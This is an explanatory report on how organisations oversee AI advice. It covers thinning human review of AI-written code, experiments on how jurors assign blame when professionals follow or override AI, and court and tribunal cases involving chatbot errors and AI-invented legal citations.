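The sponsors have a commercial interest in these results, because SAS sells banks software for managing risk and Microsoft sells them AI. A report that shows banks adopting AI faster than they can control it helps sell both kinds of product, and executives from both companies use it to call for stronger governance. The answers may still be honest, but the sponsors had a reason to ask about gaps and to set a high standard. Under that standard, a bank with many controls could still say that its governance was not "fully operational". In the British regulators' survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

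The forecast for 2031 shows that many bank leaders see the officer's final say as temporary, at least for some decisions. This doesn't contradict British firms' caution about the coming year, since the surveys asked different firms about different periods.

Some bankers doubt that giving people the final say is working well even now. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored staff will miss mistakes by AI models that are usually right. The industry has given the Bank of England similar warnings, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

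Staff could miss an AI's errors because the errors are rare. If an AI is wrong about one loan file in 200 and an officer reviews 40 files a day, the officer sees on average one mistake a week among 199 correct recommendations. The bankers' reports are evidence of concern, but they don't show how often staff miss errors. A bank could measure that by slipping files with known errors into the normal workload, as researchers did in the trials with doctors.

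### What firms say about checking

In the British government's 2026 survey, 81% of businesses that use AI said they check its output, down from 84% in 2025, according to Saxton. Among medium-sized firms, 8% said they did no checking. Judging by the percentages, about 560 of the firms interviewed in 2025 used AI, and about 1,120 in 2026. With samples of that size, a fall of three points could be due to chance. The firms also differed between the two years. The share of businesses using AI doubled, so many of those in the second survey were new to it, and the fall doesn't show that experienced users had become careless.

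The share of all businesses that used AI and did not report checking its output rose from about 2.6% in 2025 to about 6% in 2026, mainly because more businesses used AI. Use rose from 16% to 32% of businesses, and the share of those users that did not report checking rose from 16% to 19%.

A firm that answers "yes" may check every reply before a customer sees it, or read a few once a month. In follow-up interviews, the researchers found that most firms had no written policy and that their efforts to use AI responsibly were mostly informal. A manager who answers on the firm's behalf may therefore not know what employees do.

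### What happened to checking at a software company

In software, a *pull request* is a proposed set of code changes, which an AI may have written. Another developer normally reviews the changes, can comment or ask for corrections, and makes the final decision to approve or reject them. The company's system records what the reviewer did.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the work of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.5 to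 2.1. The estimate is imprecise because developers chose when to start using the tools and much of the increase came for everyone at once.

The total number of pull requests rose further, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
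|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting shares also applied in early 2025, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more checking in total, but the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

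Human reviewers also approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. A reviewer who approves silently may have read good code carefully or not read it at all. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining pull requests without comment.

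Checking became thinner mainly because there was much more code to check. Reviewers don't seem to have trusted code more because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

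Records from other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code than on all code in early 2024. The drop was 54% for code with no sign of AI, though some of that code was probably also written with AI. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without any explicit review.

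These records don't directly contradict the 81% of British businesses that say they check AI output, because the software company could truthfully say the same. It reviewed most of its code, and AI reviewed much of what people didn't. But the company would have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question before and after the share of code with a human comment fell by almost half. Few studies compare people's answers with their own records. In one, Taobao's customer service agents said they relied on AI suggestions more when they were busy, but their records did not show this.

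### What a revert rate can miss

Quality at the company did not obviously fall as people checked less. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the start. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the revert rate can stay flat while the code gets worse, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers revert 20 and repair 20. The revert rate is 2%. Output then doubles to 2,000 changes, of which 120 are faulty. If developers revert 40 and repair 80, the revert rate is still 2%, although the share of faulty changes has risen from 4% to 6%.

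Something like this may have happened at the company, where He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole (2.6 times against 1.8 times). They had no records of the bugs themselves, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. Security holes can go undetected for years, and code that works but is hard to understand may cause trouble only when someone tries to change it. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer faults and so revert fewer changes. The study counted the pull requests that were reverts but didn't trace which changes they undid, so it doesn't give a separate failure rate for AI-written code.

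### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. The study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, from 2022 to 2026, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

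| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers issue, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage, in which code X and human effort H matter equally, gives

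output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1 and AI doubles the code, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more work or AI took over some of it.

The software company gave much of its reviewing to AI. Its developers completed about twice as many pull requests, but nobody measured how much more useful its product became. Other developers may have different bottlenecks. In the GitHub data, much of the loss comes after developers submit their changes, which is consistent with slow review but also with projects that nobody meant to release.

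Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

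## Experiments on whom people blame

Doctors and loan officers may follow bad AI advice partly because they expect more blame for overriding it than for agreeing with it. To test whether this expectation is correct, researchers write short cases, called *vignettes*, in which a professional follows or rejects AI advice and someone comes to harm. Each participant reads one randomly chosen version and says who was at fault. If two versions differ only in what the AI did, any difference in blame beyond chance comes from that change. Real lawsuits rarely allow such a comparison. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that most malpractice cases end in private settlements.

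### When the AI caught what the radiologist missed

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors, in an experiment that the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the others about one who missed a cancer. They then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the standard that the law expects of a competent doctor. The table shows how many sided against the radiologist, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

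| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the problem, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It caught the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It caught the problem, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had caught the bleed than when there was no AI. Some extra blame is reasonable, because this radiologist had dismissed a correct warning. But Bernstein suspects that people also expect too much of AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he describes a common belief that AI is "magic" and never makes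 mistakes.

### What the error rates mean

The two error rates in the table answer different questions. Suppose an AI checks 1,100 brain scans:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises an alarm | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI gives the all-clear | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *false discovery rate* is the share of alarms that are wrong, here 50/100, or 50%. The *false omission rate* is the share of all-clears that are wrong, here 10/1,000, or 1%.

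In the brain-bleed case, telling participants the relevant error rate reduced blame by 24 points when the AI had caught the bleed and by 16 points when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points, and with about 136 people in each group, either could be due to chance. The evidence that disclosing error rates protects radiologists from blame therefore comes mostly from the brain-bleed case.

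Both rates can also mislead. In this example, an alarm raises the chance of a bleed from about 5% to 50%, which is a good reason to look again, but a false discovery rate of 50% makes the AI sound no better than chance. The AI missed 10 of the 60 bleeds, yet people could take its false omission rate of 1% to mean that it almost never misses one. A lawyer could make the same AI look reliable or unreliable by choosing which rate to present.

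### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A follow-up by the same group, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether blame depends on when a radiologist reads a scan. All 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist found none. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after seeing it.

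*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 74.7% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, and 52.9% against one who read it twice. In the first experiment, a similar share (56.3%) sided against a radiologist who worked without AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame.

Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for looking twice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no version had a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. The difference matters to hospitals because a second reading takes time, while recording a first opinion might take very little. According to the *American Journal of Managed Care* (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the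 AI misses the problem.

### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

Some legal scholars expected doctors to be safest from lawsuits if they kept to standard care, whatever an AI advised. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. In their vignette, a doctor chooses a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

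Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating means less blame.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
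|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In a 2020 experiment, participants rated doctors 1.22 points higher for giving a dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or unusual. They rated doctors 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's support than to normal medical practice, and doctors who received unusual advice were not rated higher for rejecting it.

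Agreement with the AI also raised ratings in the later groups, but by less. The average effect was 0.42 points among US adults, 0.50 among German doctors and 0.19 among German adults. Tacconelli and colleagues present their US result as a successful replication. The pattern did replicate, but the effect was only about a third of its earlier size. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the effect would grow as AI became more common. Attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed, since both studies excluded many participants who failed checks on attention or comprehension.

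### Blame in banks and audit firms

In the medical vignettes, participants know what the doctor and the AI each did. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, leave unclear which team member did what. In their four experiments, with about 1,800 participants, a two-member team at a bank mishandles loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The team is either two employees or an employee and an AI. Participants use a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

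Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more blame, out of 100, when the employee's teammate was an AI rather than a person. This was true for both serious misconduct and a filing error that only made another team work overtime, and even when participants imagined being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which explained part of the difference.

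Most people put the slider near the middle when both members were employees, but answers varied far more around the average when one was an AI. The slider also didn't let people blame the bank, its managers or the software vendor, so the experiments don't show that people would hold the employee mainly responsible.

Blame also seems to depend on how much the person could have done. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a flawed legal decision. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors, that rating was 3.9, and participants held the AI more responsible (4.8). Someone who formally has the final say but has little chance to use it may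 receive less blame.

For auditors, who check companies' accounts, blame depends on how reliable their software is. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked actual jurors to judge a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. Compared with an auditor who had no decision aid, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding a highly reliable aid and less responsible for following one, even though its advice was wrong. An unreliable aid made almost no difference. If jurors treat AI the same way, overriding it will become riskier for professionals as it improves.

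Using AI can also expose the firm itself to blame. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when an AI, rather than staff, had chosen which irregularities to investigate. But Libby and Witz (2024) found that using AI protected an audit firm that seemed too close to its client, because jurors then gave less weight to the apparent conflict of interest.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

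Suppose a radiologist wants only to minimise expected blame. Let p be the chance of a bleed after weighing both the scan and the AI's output, M the blame for missing a bleed, and F the blame for a false alarm. The radiologist reports a possible bleed if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

We can use the share of participants who sided against the radiologist as M. The experiments didn't measure F, so we'll suppose it is 5 on the same scale.

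| Situation | M | Radiologist reports a bleed if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 8.2% |
| AI raises an alarm | 72.9 | 6.4% |
| AI gives the all-clear | 50.0 | 9.1% |
| AI gives the all-clear, and jurors will hear that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0 | 12.8% |

If the chance p of a bleed is 7%, the radiologist would clear the patient if there were no AI, but would report a bleed if an AI had flagged one. If p is 10%, the radiologist would report a bleed if there were no AI, but would clear the patient if an AI with a 1% false omission rate had given an all-clear. Since p already includes everything the AI's answer reveals about the patient, the decision changes only because the expected blame does.

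Patients undergo unnecessary tests in the first case and face a greater risk of an untreated bleed in the second. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety, discomfort and follow-up care for patients. Correct overrides do little to offset this incentive, because an unharmed patient has no reason to sue.

In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer advises doctors to accept the AI's recommendation when in doubt, but to reject it if they strongly believe it is wrong, because rejecting it could prevent the harm altogether.

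### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best evidence that this incentive affects real decisions comes from bail hearings. In Kentucky, a judge decides during a short phone call whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A judge who doesn't require money looks mistaken if the defendant then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to require money.

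*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. A checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and judges could hear whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (below 14 points). The scoring stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about the defendant. If judges then released more people, the recommendation must have affected them in some other way, perhaps by protecting them from blame if a release went wrong.

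Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, but it also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase could come from the new information.

Albright separated the two effects by comparing defendants who scored just below and just above 14 points, who posed nearly the same risk. Those just below the line were more likely to be released without paying, by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards. By Albright's estimate, judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself added 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points to a release rate of 16%, an increase of 30% to 40%.

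This shows that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but Albright did not measure whether judges expected less blame. The judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk to take, or wanted to avoid giving the brief reason that the law required for an override. The recommendation also had the authority of state law, which a private company's AI would lack. Even so, judges often overrode it, requiring money bail in about half the cases where it advised against doing so.

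The same incentive can do good. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who loses more from an error made after departing from a recommendation. Albright notes that a recommendation could then correct a decision-maker whose priorities differ from society's. If Kentucky's judges were too cautious because they feared criticism, the new law may have offset that fear.

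### Decisions before an election or a lawsuit

Judges who face voters have more to lose from a visible mistake, so elections provide another test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Judges might have become stricter with these defendants even without an algorithm, but the pattern is consistent with judges wanting to avoid blame.

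*The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) reports an experiment with 118 professional auditors that varied the threat of a lawsuit. The auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. When the client's internal controls were also weak, they relied on it still more and became less confident in their own judgments. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, an account of the same experiment, adds that the aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. Auditors who relied on it heavily thought this would help them defend themselves in court.

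Making people feel responsible doesn't always have this effect. In the microlending experiment described earlier, evaluators used AI advice more selectively after a prompt presented them as the main authority on the decision. Unlike the auditors, they didn't have to think about defending themselves in court. An employer who wants staff to use their own judgment may therefore need to assure them that a well-reasoned override won't count against them if it turns out to be wrong.

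### From single jurors to verdicts

Reading a one-page vignette and answering alone is very different from serving on a jury, where people hear expert witnesses from both sides and then deliberate. The experts might explain the AI's error rates better than a vignette does, or they might contradict each other about them.

Small differences in how individuals judge a case can also produce large differences in jury majorities. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the participants in the brain-bleed experiment, a majority would initially side against the radiologist in 39% of juries if the AI had also missed the bleed, and in 92% if the AI had caught it. Deliberation could strengthen or reverse these majorities, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a radiologist would lose the case.

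Most claims never reach a jury, although lawyers' guesses about what a jury would do influence settlements. The vignettes also begin after the harm has happened, but a doctor's overall legal risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on how jurors react. A doctor who overrides the AI only when it is wrong will have fewer injured patients.

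## Court and tribunal cases on reliance on AI

When someone has relied on wrong AI output, courts and tribunals have mostly held the company or professional who used the AI responsible. In the cases below, no AI supplier has yet had to pay, although Workday, which sells hiring software, is defending a lawsuit that could change this. Not all of the rulings settle who pays, because some only allow a claim to go forward.

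### A company and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought outbound and return tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

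In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

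He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (Two of his sums are wrong by C$10 each. On his own reasoning, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The ruling is famous but carries little legal weight, because decisions of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a superficial analysis of the problem. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, Rivers's reasoning would also apply to a modern language model, because he treated the chatbot like any other page on the site.

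Nobody at Air Canada checked the chatbot's reply before Moffatt read it. A human agent might have caught the mistake, but adding one would not have changed who was liable for errors, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's careless statements too.

Deloitte's Australian firm accepted a similar responsibility in 2025 without going to court. A government department had hired it for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and gave up the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's recommendations were unaffected. Because the two sides settled privately, we don't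 know what a court would have made Deloitte repay.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. A colleague signed the brief citing them without looking them up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and when the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also invented.

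The lawyer who did the research told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a search engine and had not known it could fabricate cases. The lawyer who signed the brief had trusted his colleague. An American lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Despite the lawyers' explanations, he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two of them and their firm jointly.

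The judge penalised the lawyers for bad faith as well as for relying on ChatGPT. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. Later judges have also said that candour matters. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a court regards over-reliance by itself.

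The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) is the leading English judgment. It deals with two cases in which lawyers relied on someone else's research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risks for Litigation Lawyers* (Bird and Laird, 2025) describes the cases in detail.

In *Ayinde*, a law centre challenged a council's housing decision for a client. A pupil barrister, a trainee, drafted the legal arguments and cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre's solicitor had never checked a barrister's citations and had not thought he needed to. When the council queried the cases, the law centre called the errors "cosmetic" in a reply written mostly by the pupil. A judge ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

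The pupil said she might have picked up the cases from AI summaries in her internet search results. The High Court rejected this explanation and concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI and lied about it. That was enough to start proceedings for contempt of court, but the judges chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior and might have had poor supervision. They referred her and the solicitor to their regulators, and asked the barristers' regulator to examine her supervisors.

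In *Al-Haroun*, the client did the research with AI tools and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 cases cited to the court, 18 did not exist. The client accepted the blame and asked the court to absolve the solicitor. The judges refused because a solicitor has to check the material himself. They referred him to his regulator.

The High Court also put duties on people who did not use the AI themselves. According to *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), lawyers must check AI research even when someone else did it, and heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone complies. So a person higher up can be accountable for AI advice without having known it came from AI.

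That may happen often, since search engines now show AI answers to people who did not ask for them. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search.

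### The count of filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

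The number of new cases per quarter may have peaked. Charlotin has recorded 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but part of it is probably due to delays in finding cases. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, from the 2,184 that Vaquill reported. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising.

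Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a fine or other payment | 158 (median $3,000) |

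In 466 of the 587 lawyers' cases, nobody recorded which AI tool produced the error. Where the tool is known, it is most often ChatGPT, but some lawyers used products built for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such products produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

It is sometimes unclear whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly but denied using generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the court did not decide where the citations came from, but another tracker listed the case as an AI incident. The court removed the citations and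 referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. English totals are much smaller. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a barrister's list of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 100 in October.

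### Suing the supplier of the software

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers that used its screening software, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and every one rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

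Workday mainly argued that it only supplies software and its customers do the hiring. American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

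The supplier's liability therefore depends partly on whether the employer makes the final decision. Workday looks more like an agent if recruiters let its software reject applications that none of them has looked at than if they make the decisions themselves and use the software only to sort applications. The company told HR Dive (2026) that its products are built "with a focus on human decision-making".

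The case has since grown:

- In May 2025, Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). She did so even though employers may have used the software's output in different ways, as DWT (2025) notes.
- In March 2026, she ruled that job applicants can bring age claims based on *disparate impact*, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it.
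- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law. Workday had not disputed that it designed and controlled the tools from its headquarters there, HR Dive reports.
- In July 2026, she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. If the applicants win, other suppliers of hiring software could face liability for AI advice even when an employer formally makes the decision.

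### Whether the reviewer really decided

Two American lawsuits over health insurance turn on whether a human approval counts as a decision.

The first case, filed in 2023, concerns UnitedHealth and a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients allege that the company used the estimate to cut off payment, overriding the patients' own doctors. They also allege that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. An employee under such a target formally makes the final decision but can hardly ever depart from the prediction. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and does not decide coverage.

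In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own policy documents told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. If the program made them instead, the company may have broken its promise, even if the program's estimates were accurate.

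The second lawsuit concerns Cigna and a system that compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna says the system is simple sorting software, not AI. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed because, under the insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to judge whether treatment was necessary.

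Both rulings show how a promise of human judgment can itself create liability, though neither establishes how the companies made their decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling, the European Union's highest court considered a related question about credit scores under data protection law.

### Testing the "moral crumple zone"

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the human operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice at manual flying had to handle an emergency.

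The claim is that the nearest person takes the blame and that this person had little control. The cases that have reached an outcome fit the first part of the claim much better than the second.

| Case | Who bore the consequences | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The airline | Tested the chatbot against its own refund rules |
| *Mata* | Two lawyers and their firm | Looked up the cases |
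| *Ayinde* | A pupil barrister and a law centre | Looked up five cases |
| *Al-Haroun* | A solicitor | Looked up 45 cases |
| Deloitte's report | The firm | Checked the references |

The lawyers had the time, the authority and the means to find the errors. In *Ayinde*, the person with the least control was a paralegal who had followed the solicitor's and the pupil's instructions, and the High Court found that she was not at fault in any way. In an earlier case in Colorado, a lawyer who had filed fake citations falsely blamed a legal intern. According to Vaquill, he was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of the suspension.

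In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, the court penalised a lawyer but not his firm. The lawyer had used AI to revise a brief, and his opponents complained that it contained invented quotations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It did not penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer had some influence over the firm's use of AI, as he chaired its AI subcommittee.

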